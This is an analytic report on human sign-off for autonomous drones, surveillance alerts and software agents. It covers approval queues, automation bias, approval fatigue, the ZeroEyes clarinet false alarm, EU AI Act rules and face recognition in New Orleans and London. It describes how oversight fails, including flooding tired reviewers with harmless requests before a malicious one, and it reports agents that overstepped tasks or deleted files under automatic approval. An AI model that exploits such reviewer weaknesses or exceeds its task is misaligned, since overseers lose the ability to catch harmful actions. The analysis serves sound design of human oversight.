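Much of this variation comes from how often each machine needs a person. In 2006, Galster and colleagues gave operators four, six or eight aircraft and found that the number of targets affected perceived workload more than the number of aircraft did. This is consistent with the queue, since twelve drones over an empty field may send fewer requests than two over a marketplace. A site should therefore set its limit in requests per hour at the busiest time it expects, and work out the number of drones from that.

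Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study from a swarm programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. One person supervised 100 ground and air vehicles, with an estimated workload that ranged between normal and overload during the mission. At the compound's rate, 100 drones would send 600 one-minute requests an hour, ten times as many as one person can answer. One person can supervise this many vehicles only if very few of them send requests about their own actions, so the study is not evidence that one person can authorise the actions of 100 drones.

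Adding drones may not be worthwhile for a site, even if one operator can handle them. Nehme and Cummings note that fan-out is not connected to how well the mission goes. They describe an alternative method, which involves adding the cost of missed targets to the cost of running the vehicles and finding the range of team sizes where the total is lowest.

Two of Cummings and Mitchell's participants reacted to overload in different ways. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. Two people are weak evidence, but a site could plan for overload by deciding in advance which drones should land or return to a simple route, so that the commander does not have to choose during an attack.

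### Shortening the queue

With nine drones and an average wait of ten minutes, the compound's commander has four main remedies, and each gives up something different.

The first is to approve plans instead of steps. In *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones*, Cleland-Huang and Agrawal (2020) describe a design for emergency crews in which the user picks a type of mission, marks an area on the map and gives one order to the whole group. The software then works out which drones should respond. Cleland-Huang and Agrawal consider it riskier for the user to pick a particular drone, because its battery may be low. Studying one plan for all nine drones for ten minutes each hour would take a sixth of the commander's time instead of nine-tenths. As with any broad approval, the commander would no longer see the individual choices. The approach also saves time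 only if the plan lasts. If events forced a new plan every ten minutes, and each took ten minutes to study, the commander would again have no time to spare.

Priority queues keep every request and change only the order in which the commander answers them. Suppose one request in ten concerns an armed person and goes to the front. The commander answers these in 2 minutes on average, and the others wait 10.9 minutes instead of 10. This is a very good trade-off, but it gets worse as more requests count as urgent. If half of them do, the urgent ones take 2.6 minutes and the rest 17.4. Letting an urgent request interrupt the current one would save more time, but the commander would have to return to the interrupted question later. Chen and colleagues cite consistent findings that people are slower and make more mistakes after switching tasks.

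The commander loses control over which requests they see first, because software ranks the requests before any person sees them. If a drone mistakes a rifle for an umbrella, its request goes to the back of the queue. The problem is worse under management by exception, where an agent announces an action and proceeds unless someone objects, because the time to object may run out before anyone reads the announcement.

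Hiring a second operator is the most expensive option but preserves the most oversight. Two commanders with five drones each would answer requests in 2 minutes on average. If they shared all ten drones and each took the next request in line, the average would fall to 1 minute 20 seconds, because neither would sit idle while the other had a backlog. With a shared queue, however, the second commander may not know why the first refused a descent over the white van, and a repeated request could get a different answer. The screen should show earlier requests about the same target and their answers.

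The last remedy is to replace approvals with notices when the drone can undo the action. Agrawal and colleagues' rescue drone already works this way at its higher autonomy level. Suppose two-thirds of the compound's requests are for reversible actions, and the commander can read a notice in ten seconds. Nine drones would then take up 40 per cent of the commander's time instead of 90, and the remaining requests would get an answer in about a minute and a half if the commander handled them before the notices. However, the commander could no longer prevent the reversible actions, and could end them only if somebody read the notice.

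Cummings and Mitchell similarly doubt that management by exception is acceptable for releasing weapons, but consider higher levels of automation more suitable for passive missions such as reconnaissance. This is too permissive for surveillance, because watching someone can have effects that the drone cannot reverse. A drone that has followed a man home can fly back to the compound, but that does not undo the disclosure of where he lives. Changing altitude over an empty field, switching to another patrol route or turning a camera towards a noise are good candidates for a notice. Following a person or taking close-up pictures should continue to need approval, even though the drone can stop doing either.

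The compound should start with the notices, because they remove work from the queue with little harm to anyone outside the fence, and then give priority to requests about armed people. If the commander is still busy for more than 70 per cent of the worst hour, the site needs a second operator or fewer drones.

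## Whether human sign-off catches errors

A shorter queue gives the commander more time for each request, but an approver needs more than time. Approval works as a check only under four conditions:

- The approver has the information that would reveal an error.
- The approver has enough time to study it.
- The approver is competent to judge it.
- The approver can refuse without suffering for it.

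If any one of these fails, an error can get through. A guard who studies a picture of a bush for an hour still can't see the man behind it, and a guard who spots a mistake may still approve it if guards are reprimanded for every refusal.

### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles

On 9 December 2025, an alert from a gun detection system sent police to Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, and the school went into lockdown. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that police were looking for a man in camouflage who was holding a suspected weapon as if it were a shouldered rifle. An officer searched classrooms without finding him. Dispatchers then said the weapon might be a band instrument, and the officer found a student with a clarinet in the band room. The student was dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a dress-up day. According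 to News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), he was wearing a tactical vest.

The vendor, ZeroEyes, has analysts review every detection before it alerts anyone. ZeroEyes says on its website that the analyst sees an image with a green box around the supposed gun. The company told Undark that the analysts have no live feed from the cameras. Co-founder Sam Alaimo told the Post that the image in this case showed the student apparently aiming at a door, and that the student strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad".

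None of the published accounts includes how long the analysts looked or how sure they were. Alaimo defended their decision, saying that neither ZeroEyes nor the school considered it an error because it was better to send police than not to. He said school officials want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". The superintendent also said the system had worked as intended.

By that standard the decision is defensible, since even a doubtful alert is worth sending when a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. But analysts who follow this rule will remove few of the software's more convincing mistakes. According to Tyndall Air Force Base, the software itself sends an alert for anything that even remotely resembles a gun and leaves people to decide whether the threat is real. If the software and the analysts both forward doubtful cases, the human check filters out much less than a customer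 might expect. One version of the vendor's page says human verification "ensures zero false positives", which is hard to reconcile with sending alerts on a fraction of a doubt. Another version says only that it "minimizes false positives".

The two news reports differ on a detail that determines which of the four conditions failed. In the Post's account, dispatchers recognised the possible instrument when they looked more closely at the flagged image. If so, the analysts had the information but may have lacked the time to use it. ZeroEyes advertises that it can go from verification to notification in three to five seconds. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that reviewers who believe seconds may be critical will err on the side of calling the object a weapon. News 6 reports instead that the correction came from a review of the school's cameras, which would mean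 the dispatchers had information the analysts lacked.

The analysts probably also didn't know that students were in costume that day, which any teacher could have told them. ZeroEyes hires people with military or police experience because they are good at identifying guns, but that experience does not help them recognise a costume. The analysts could send the alert at once, marked as unconfirmed, and call the school while the police were on their way, since waiting for the school office to answer the phone would be dangerous if the gun were real.

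### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. The clarinet case is weak evidence of it, because an analyst might have misread the same picture without seeing the green box. Experiments can help separate the effect of the machine's output from the difficulty of the picture.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed people 90-second recordings of simulated search missions. The recordings displayed the drones' actions and the reasons for them. In one video, a drone mistakes an object on the ground for a person and begins to track it. Seven people with drone experience, including pilots and developers, watched this video, and five believed a person was there.

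The researchers also recruited 78 online workers without drone experience, who watched one video each. Those who saw the false detection got 23 per cent of the mission's status right on average, compared with 62.5 per cent for those who saw a drone respond correctly to mist. Automation bias cannot explain the whole gap, because the videos differed in other ways. About four in five of the workers who saw the false detection said they had checked the drone's camera picture or wanted to, and this video drew most of the complaints about hard-to-recognise objects. Some workers may have checked the picture but been unable to tell whether the detection was correct.

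Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study can't establish their conclusion that the explanations made automation bias worse, because every video included an explanation. More detailed explanations can, however, leave an approver less well informed. In the videos where two drones reported events at once, 64 per cent of the workers understood both events with short explanations, but only 48 per cent did with detailed ones.

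Face matching provides a cleaner test of how a verdict affects judgement. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked several hundred volunteers to rate how alike two faces were. Some saw a label saying that a computer or another person had already judged the faces to be the same or different. The label moved their ratings by about one step on the scale, whether it named a computer or a person. Volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with or without the label, but it changed how similar two faces had to look before they called them a match. An approver can therefore examine the picture properly and still lean towards the machine's answer.

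The form of the software's advice also affects how well people catch its errors. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people chose which units should attack which targets. When the software was usually right, its occasional errors reduced their accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it only organised the information.

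Even without automation bias, the approver may not be good enough at the task. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software finds the most similar faces in a database, and a person decides whether the applicant is among them. Participants were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, though highly trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. A site should therefore test whether its guards can match faces, even those with ten years' experience.

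### Approving what software agents do

People who work with software agents answer far more requests than a compound's commander does. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent systems on the market asked users to approve actions as the agent worked. They argue that so many companies chose human controls because they are more reliable than the automated alternatives. That may be so, but approval prompts are also easy to build and make users share responsibility for what follows, so their popularity is poor evidence that they work. Wang and colleagues also consider runtime approval the most burdensome of the widely used controls.

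*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or had flaws that might let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 31 of these, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains. A drone's approval request, such as "Approve route 7?", has the same fault if the commander can't see that route 7 passes over the neighbours' gardens.

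In 80 reports, some of which also involved a poor prompt, the agent's actions went ahead under automatic approval. These cases provide little evidence of how well people judge requests, since nobody was judging them. They are better evidence of what people do when they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Zhong and colleagues studied only public reports of problems, so they could not count the times someone read a prompt and prevented the damage.

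People who answer permission prompts describe both care and haste. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| What they reported | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
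| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

People are describing their own behaviour here, and they probably make it sound better than it was. Even so, the first two rows suggest that many approvers save their attention for requests that look dangerous. That is sensible if approvers can recognise the dangerous requests by how they look, but one interviewee approved an action expecting one thing and the agent did another.

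There is less evidence on whether people feel free to refuse. Nobody punishes a programmer for pressing "no", but a refusal holds up the programmer's own work. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. ZeroEyes analysts have a different reason to approve, because they can expect far more blame for dismissing a real gun than for forwarding an alert about a clarinet mistaken for one. A site can reduce the pressure to approve by supporting staff whose reasonable refusals turn out to be wrong, and by giving the drone something useful to do after a refusal.

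### What a 93 per cent approval rate means

Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts. A perfect approver would do the same if 93 per cent of the prompts deserved approval, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness, though people often treat it as proof. The table shows three imaginary approvers who each receive 1,000 requests, 70 of them harmful.

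| Approver | Good requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 930 of 930 | 0 of 70 | 93% |
| Refuses 7 per cent at random | 865 of 930 | 65 of 70 | 93% |
| Refuses only good requests | 860 of 930 | 70 of 70 | 93% |

The approval rate can't distinguish good approvers from bad ones unless it is known which requests were harmful. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which this was known, because the agent's day of actions was simulated. The 113 people supervising the agent explicitly approved most of the actions in which it overstepped its task. This is much stronger evidence of poor checking than the 93 per cent approval rate, although people may not have much reason to be careful in a simulation.

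### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is a decline in how carefully a person reviews requests as the number of requests grows. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents had become less careful over time, but some of them may have learned which requests were safe. To tell fatigue from learning, a researcher would have to check whether these people missed more of the harmful requests.

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe because reviewers get tired. The paper includes some measurements, but its main conclusion comes from a simulation.

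Turan labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. Many were difficult cases. A language model then labelled the same actions while playing three different reviewers. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one 45. If human reviewers differ as much as these simulated ones, some approvals that look careless to one supervisor will look reasonable to another.

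In the simulation, Turan assumes that a reviewer judges the first *C* requests perfectly. After that, each request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 per cent. The reviewer's reliability at request number *n* is therefore

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With *C* set at 25, a system that sent every action to the reviewer let through 57 per cent of the dangerous ones. The best setting sent 64 per cent of actions to the reviewer and let through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers.

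Fatigue alone would not produce the result, even in this model. The most tired reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five, whereas an action that skips review goes ahead. Asking less often therefore helps only if the requests that skip review are mostly harmless. Suppose the compound's drones make 100 requests in a night, ten of them harmful and scattered at random, and the commander tires as Turan assumes:

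| What the commander reviews | Harmful requests caught, on average |
|---|---|
| All 100 requests | 5.6 of 10 |
| 39, after a good filter removes 60 harmless requests and one harmful one | 8.5 of 10 |
| 39, chosen at random | 3.7 of 10 |

A site that cuts its approval requests without checking what it has cut may end up with the result in the last row of the table. An opponent can also exploit reviewers' fatigue by provoking harmless requests before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, a system that sends 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer lets a malicious action through 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless ones.

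### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4 per cent. The second 0.2 is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses, and it is rarely so low in practice.

Two reviewers may miss the same errors partly because the same pictures are hard for everyone. Suppose that one error in five is hard, and that each reviewer misses 80 per cent of the hard errors and 5 per cent of the easy ones. Each reviewer then misses 20 per cent of all errors. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same error only 4 per cent of the time, but here both miss about 13 per cent, even if they work separately and never confer.

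Deference can remove the rest of the gain. If the second reviewer copies the first, the pair misses the full 20 per cent that one reviewer would miss alone. Volunteers in Howard and colleagues' study leaned towards an earlier verdict even when they believed it came from a person, so a reviewer who can see a colleague's answer is no longer fully independent. Each reviewer may also take less care, believing the other will catch any mistake.

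A second reviewer is most useful when they work from different evidence and answer before seeing the first reviewer's decision. At the compound, one person could examine the drone's picture while the other checked the list of contractors and the view from a fixed camera. At Lawton Chiles, the dispatchers in effect became second reviewers, but only after police were inside the school.

A second reviewer also changes how often the site rejects good requests. If both must approve and each wrongly refuses 10 per cent of good requests, independent reviewers will together refuse 19 per cent, which for gun alerts would mean dismissing almost one real gun in five. If either analyst could send the alert alone, they would dismiss only 1 per cent of real guns, but 36 per cent of false detections would get through, compared with 20 per cent with one analyst. EU law requires two people to confirm some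 face matches, where a wrongful arrest is a serious risk and there is often time to check. Requiring two confirmations is much harder to justify for an apparent gunman in a corridor.

### Green's argument

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the requirement makes flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, and lets agencies and vendors blame the human overseer when a system causes harm.

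Under Green's proposal, before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine that case and reject it.

The clarinet case fits the first half of his argument well. ZeroEyes uses its analysts as a selling point, and its promise of zero false positives depends on them. The second half fits less well, because nobody publicly blamed the analysts. The company denied making an error, and any blame fell on the boy with the clarinet, since the principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

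Defenders of human approval can accept much of Green's evidence and still argue that sites have made little effort to carry out approval properly. One remedy is to test reviewers with known errors. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. The compound could occasionally add a false request to the queue and cancel it automatically if the commander approves it. This would show what share of harmful requests get through, which the approval rate doesn't measure.

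Estimating a commander's miss rate takes a fair number of tests. A commander who catches 20 out of 20 false requests could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). The tests also affect the miss rate. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for tools in artificial luggage images missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Frequent tests should therefore make the commander more alert, but the site would have to keep running them to keep the benefit.

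Another remedy is to have analysts look at the picture without the green box and record what the person is holding before they see the software's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs which made people think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own answer first, reduced overreliance on the software. Participants liked those designs least. The box also helps analysts find small objects in a crowded corridor, so removing it slows the search. The remedy therefore suits a request to follow a vehicle better than a possible shooting, when there is less time.

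The remaining reply is to ask less often and make each question easier to answer. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user reviews them together, and interrupts the work only for sensitive access such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In 11 further tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the other three depended on the user's final review. A surveillance system could likewise hold back a watch list entry until someone had checked it. It can't do this with a flight over someone's garden, so the drone still has to ask beforehand.

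These remedies would help produce the evidence about reviewers that Green wants, but he also asks whether the agency should be using the system at all. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the Seminole County school district pays $250,000 for its subscription and that officials would not say whether the system had ever foiled an actual threat. Even if a reviewer caught every false alarm, that would not show whether the system had foiled one.

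## What the law requires before a surveillance alert is acted on

A site can choose most of its own rules about when a drone or camera must involve a person, but the law may set the rule when software recognises someone's face. A legal rule can be broken into the same parts as the commander's rules for the compound: what triggers it, who must approve, what they approve, by when, and what happens in an emergency.

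The EU's AI Act has two such rules about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. One rule covers acting on a match and the other covers switching the system on.

### Two people for each match

Article 14(5) bars the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, from taking any action or decision based on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

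Under this authorisation requirement, the deployer needs the second person's consent before acting on an alert. There is no deadline, so the deployer has to wait for as long as that person takes to answer.

Article 14 requires the two reviewers to verify an alert "separately", which should prevent the second from copying the first, but it doesn't define the word. Recital 73, part of the Act's preamble, helps only a little. In the version that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. A careful deployer would hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, but a careless one might let a guard and a supervisor look at one screen together and count that as two verifications.

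"Action" is a broad word too. Suppose a drone guarding a warehouse in Lyon matches a man at the fence to a list of known thieves. (EU data protection law might well forbid the face recognition itself.) On a plain reading, following him because of the match is an action, so the drone must first wait for two people to confirm the match, and it may lose him in the meantime. It may follow him at once if it does so because he is walking away from a hole in the fence, which doesn't depend on who he is. The rule also doesn't apply to gun detection, such as the software that mistook a clarinet for a rifle, because gun detection doesn't identify people.

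The Act exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses from the two-person check only where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. The exception covers the uses in which a wrong match can most easily lead to an arrest, and some of those in which a delay can do the most harm.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14(5) yet. The Act's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for biometric identification and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

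### A court before the cameras start

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans police from using real-time biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes. Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. According to Prighter's copy of the article, they must weigh the harm of not using it against the consequences for everyone's rights.

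Each use also needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, as *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* sets out. The police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an urgent case they may start without authorisation, but *Prohibited AI Practices*, a guide to the Act, notes that they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

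| Part of the rule | Article 14(5) | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The deployer wants to act on an identification | Police want to use real-time identification in a public place |
| Who approves | At least two competent people | A court or independent authority |
| What they approve | One match | One use, with limits on time, place and persons |
| By when | Before any action on the match | Before the use starts |
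| Emergency | No urgent procedure, but the law may exempt police and border uses | Police may start at once and apply within 24 hours |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 | 2 February 2025 |

The approvals in the two columns serve different purposes. Suppose a judge lets police search for a kidnapper at a railway station for 48 hours, and 200,000 people pass the cameras. If the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000, the police will get two false matches on average. The judge can decide whether the search is worth that risk, but can't assess either match, because neither has happened yet.

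Approving the deployment also adds no delay between a match and the response, because the judge has decided beforehand. Approving each match does add a delay, but it can catch individual mistakes, which approving the deployment cannot. Article 5 partly covers this gap by forbidding any decision based solely on the system's output that has an adverse legal effect on a person, but it doesn't specify how much more the police need. From December 2027, they will also need two people to confirm each match, unless the law exempts them.

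### Alerts on officers' phones in New Orleans

New Orleans required its police to go through other people to get a name from a photograph, but for about two years they received names another way. The city's 2022 ordinance allowed face recognition only after an incident and only on still images, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*. The police had to send searches through the state's fusion centre, an office that pools information for law enforcement agencies, and report on them to the city council.

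The other route was Project NOLA, a non-profit with more than 200 face-recognition cameras, founded by the former police detective Bryan Lagarde. Bolts reports that Project NOLA buys and places the cameras, maintains the list of suspects and monitors the footage from an office on the University of New Orleans campus. When the software found a possible match, an app sent officers the person's name and current location, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*.

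The Washington Post revealed the arrangement in May 2025. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) reports that the police had already paused the alerts in April, after the Post began asking questions. According to the radio station ALT 92.3's summary of a television interview, superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick acted after discovering that some officers had downloaded the app. "We weren't sure it fully squared with the city's ordinance," she said.

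Sarah Whittington of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana told NPR that the alerts were illegal because the ordinance did not allow live face recognition from a third party (Michigan Public, 2025). Lagarde says he was open about the technology from the start.

On the terms as reported, Whittington has the stronger argument, because a live alert is neither a still image nor a search through the state centre. Kirkpatrick's doubt makes more sense if the ordinance is read as a rule about how police may search, since Project NOLA did the searching and sent her officers the result. A rule like Article 14(5), which restricts acting on a match, is harder to avoid by having someone else search, though it binds only the deployer. If a private network were the deployer, two people would have to check each match before the network sent it to the police, since sending it is an action.

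The ordinance also had no equivalent of a runtime monitor. An officer could install an app and receive alerts without any software checking whether anyone at the state centre had seen them. Alerts that bypassed the centre would also have been missing from its reports to the council, so the council had no regular way to learn about them.

The officer holding the phone did see every alert. But that officer was both the reviewer and the person who would make the stop, and received a name and a location before doing any checking.

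Kirkpatrick then asked the council to loosen the rules. The draft ordinance, number 35,137 according to Agaro's *Project Dystopia* (2025), would have authorised the live system. Biometric Update says police could have used it to find wanted people, missing people and suspects in violent crimes. In September 2025, Axios reported that the council had put off its decision (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*). There is no public sign of a vote since, so the 2022 ordinance appears to be still in force as of October 2026.

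The pause covered face-recognition alerts, and Project NOLA's other work with law enforcement continued. In the December 2025 NPR report, Lagarde described passing on details of drug dealing, such as who was armed, once the information "rises to a certain level". The person who makes that judgement works for Project NOLA, not the city.

### An officer decides in London

London's Metropolitan Police also relies on officers to judge live matches, but it runs the system itself and publishes results. The force says officers park a van with cameras at a location agreed beforehand and film people walking past. The software compares their faces with a watch list. When it raises an alert, officers nearby compare the pictures with the person in front of them and decide whether to make a stop. The process does not require a court's approval or a second person to confirm the match.

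The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition deployments led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The system falsely alerted officers to ten people, and the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the police arrested none of them.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) reports that more than three million faces were scanned. With ten false alerts, that is about one for every 300,000 faces, whereas the hypothetical gun detector for the compound wrongly flagged one unarmed person in 100. This low rate is why most of the London alerts can be correct even though very few passers-by are on the list. South West Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, though the 2020 figure may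 come from very few alerts, since seven false ones out of eight would give exactly 87.5. If the 2025 share held for the whole reporting year, there were roughly 2,000 alerts in total, and about half of them led to an arrest.

A correct match is not always a reason for an arrest, though. Big Brother Watch objects that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The figures also leave out wanted people the cameras missed.

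The ten false alerts are the only evidence here of how well officers catch the software's mistakes. According to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke briefly to the other six. Officers may have noticed the mismatch in the four cases without a stop, or lost the person in the crowd. Comparing the pictures was therefore enough in at most four cases, and the other six took a conversation. Eight of the ten people were black. Ten cases are too few to separate the software's errors from the effects of where the police parked the vans and who was on the list, but that is not a reason to dismiss the pattern.

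Officers don't always recognise a false match even after talking to the person they have stopped. In February 2024, before the period the report covers, officers stopped Shaun Thompson after a false match. South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. The officers had the authority to let him go, but they gave the match more weight than his documents, which were better evidence. Thompson has since brought a legal challenge against the force.

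### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This is looser than the rule people often cite it for, that a human must approve what a military machine does. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that "appropriate levels" has no agreed definition, and that in 2016 American diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not govern how the compound's drone detects, profiles and follows people. Even an armed system may find, track and rank potential targets without human approval. If it is semi-autonomous, an operator must select the targets it engages,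 individually or as a specific group. An autonomous weapon may select and engage targets without further human input, but most such weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Those officials approve a type of weapon, which is even further from approving a single detection than a judge's approval of a deployment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive their review in urgent cases.

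On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum requiring the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to a rapid revision and asked in a letter how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgment (Gallego, 2026). No revised directive appears to have become public by early October, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

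### Delay and mistaken identity

The case against these rules is that a suspect can leave while reviewers check the match. Suppose two reviewers check it at the same time, each taking 30 seconds on average, with the same random variation as the requests in the commander's queue. Both will have answered after 45 seconds on average, by which time a man walking at a normal pace has gone about 60 metres. Officers can still find him in an open street, but at a station he may have boarded a train. The second reviewer may also be busy, and Article 14(5) has no urgent procedure for a stadium or shopping centre operator that identifies a dangerous person.

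On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on equipment for stopping hostile drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memorandum is about getting systems to the troops and leaves the rules for operating them unchanged, so it supports the claim that approvals slow preparation, which can take months, but is little evidence about a check that takes seconds. It also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, which should discourage lazy refusals. But if approvals need no explanation, busy officials have a reason to approve requests.

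The opposing argument is that a false match is dangerous because someone acts on it quickly. An officer who receives a name and a location arrives expecting a wanted person, possibly armed, and has had no time to look for evidence against the match. At Kenwood High School, pausing to check the alert's status before the police set off would probably have spared the four students.

Randal Reid's wrongful arrest after a face-recognition search, which the ACLU uses to illustrate the danger in New Orleans, is a poor example of the harm that speed does. Police arrested Reid in Georgia on a warrant for thefts in Louisiana, so investigators had time to check, and a judge had signed the warrant. Like Thompson's 30 minutes, his case suggests that slowing a response down gives people a chance to find the mistake, but they also have to look for it and be willing to believe what they find.

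Delay does the most harm before officers have found the person, while a mistake does the most harm once they use force or make an arrest. Police could therefore keep a matched person in sight, or approach them and ask for a name, on one officer's judgement. They would need a second person's confirmation before detaining anyone based on the match, unless somebody's life was in immediate danger. In that case the confirmation could follow within a fixed time, as the authorisation does under Article 5.

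Even approaching someone because of a match probably counts as an action under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, so police in the EU would need an exemption to do it before two people have verified the match. A national law could exempt the approach and keep the two-person check for the arrest.

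## Rules that change with the situation

The rule "report every person" suits a desert but not a marketplace. As Haije points out, the plans a commander wants depend on the situation as well as the task. In severe weather, the commander may want the drone to stay close because it could lose radio contact. Over a city, the commander may want it to fly higher to avoid annoying people. A fixed rule that is loose enough for every situation permits bad plans in some of them, while one strict enough for the worst situation excludes good plans in easier ones.

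A rule can adapt in three ways. The commander can change it, it can switch when a preset condition is met, or the drone can learn when it applies from the commander's past choices. The main difference is who or what has to detect that the situation has changed.

### Changing the rule by hand

People may know things that a drone's planning software cannot represent. Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, tested whether people can use such knowledge to improve surveillance plans. Their 24 participants supervised simulated drones that had to photograph unidentified vessels, among other jobs. In each of six tasks, participants saw a finished plan and then an intelligence update that undermined it, such as a report of fog over two squares of the map. The software could not represent fog, so participants had to give instructions in other terms, such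 as a ban on taking photographs in those squares. They wrote these in plain English, and the researchers translated them into temporal logic by hand.

The new plans scored about 10 per cent higher than the originals on average, and only nine of the 144 failed to improve. In the fog task, the new plans beat the routes that participants had drawn, because a ban on two squares left the planner free to find a shorter route. In a task with a hostile vessel that carried missiles, they did worse than the drawn routes because the instructions did not control the drones as intended. Participants never saw the plans that their instructions produced, and Singh and colleagues believe that participants would have corrected the instructions if they had.

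The simulated drones had no action for asking a person anything, so the study doesn't test interaction constraints. Thinking, translating and replanning took more than ten minutes per task, which is acceptable when the weather changes but too slow when someone is at the fence. A language model could probably do the translating now, although the one that wrote rules for AgentSpec wrongly banned a robot from watering houseplants.

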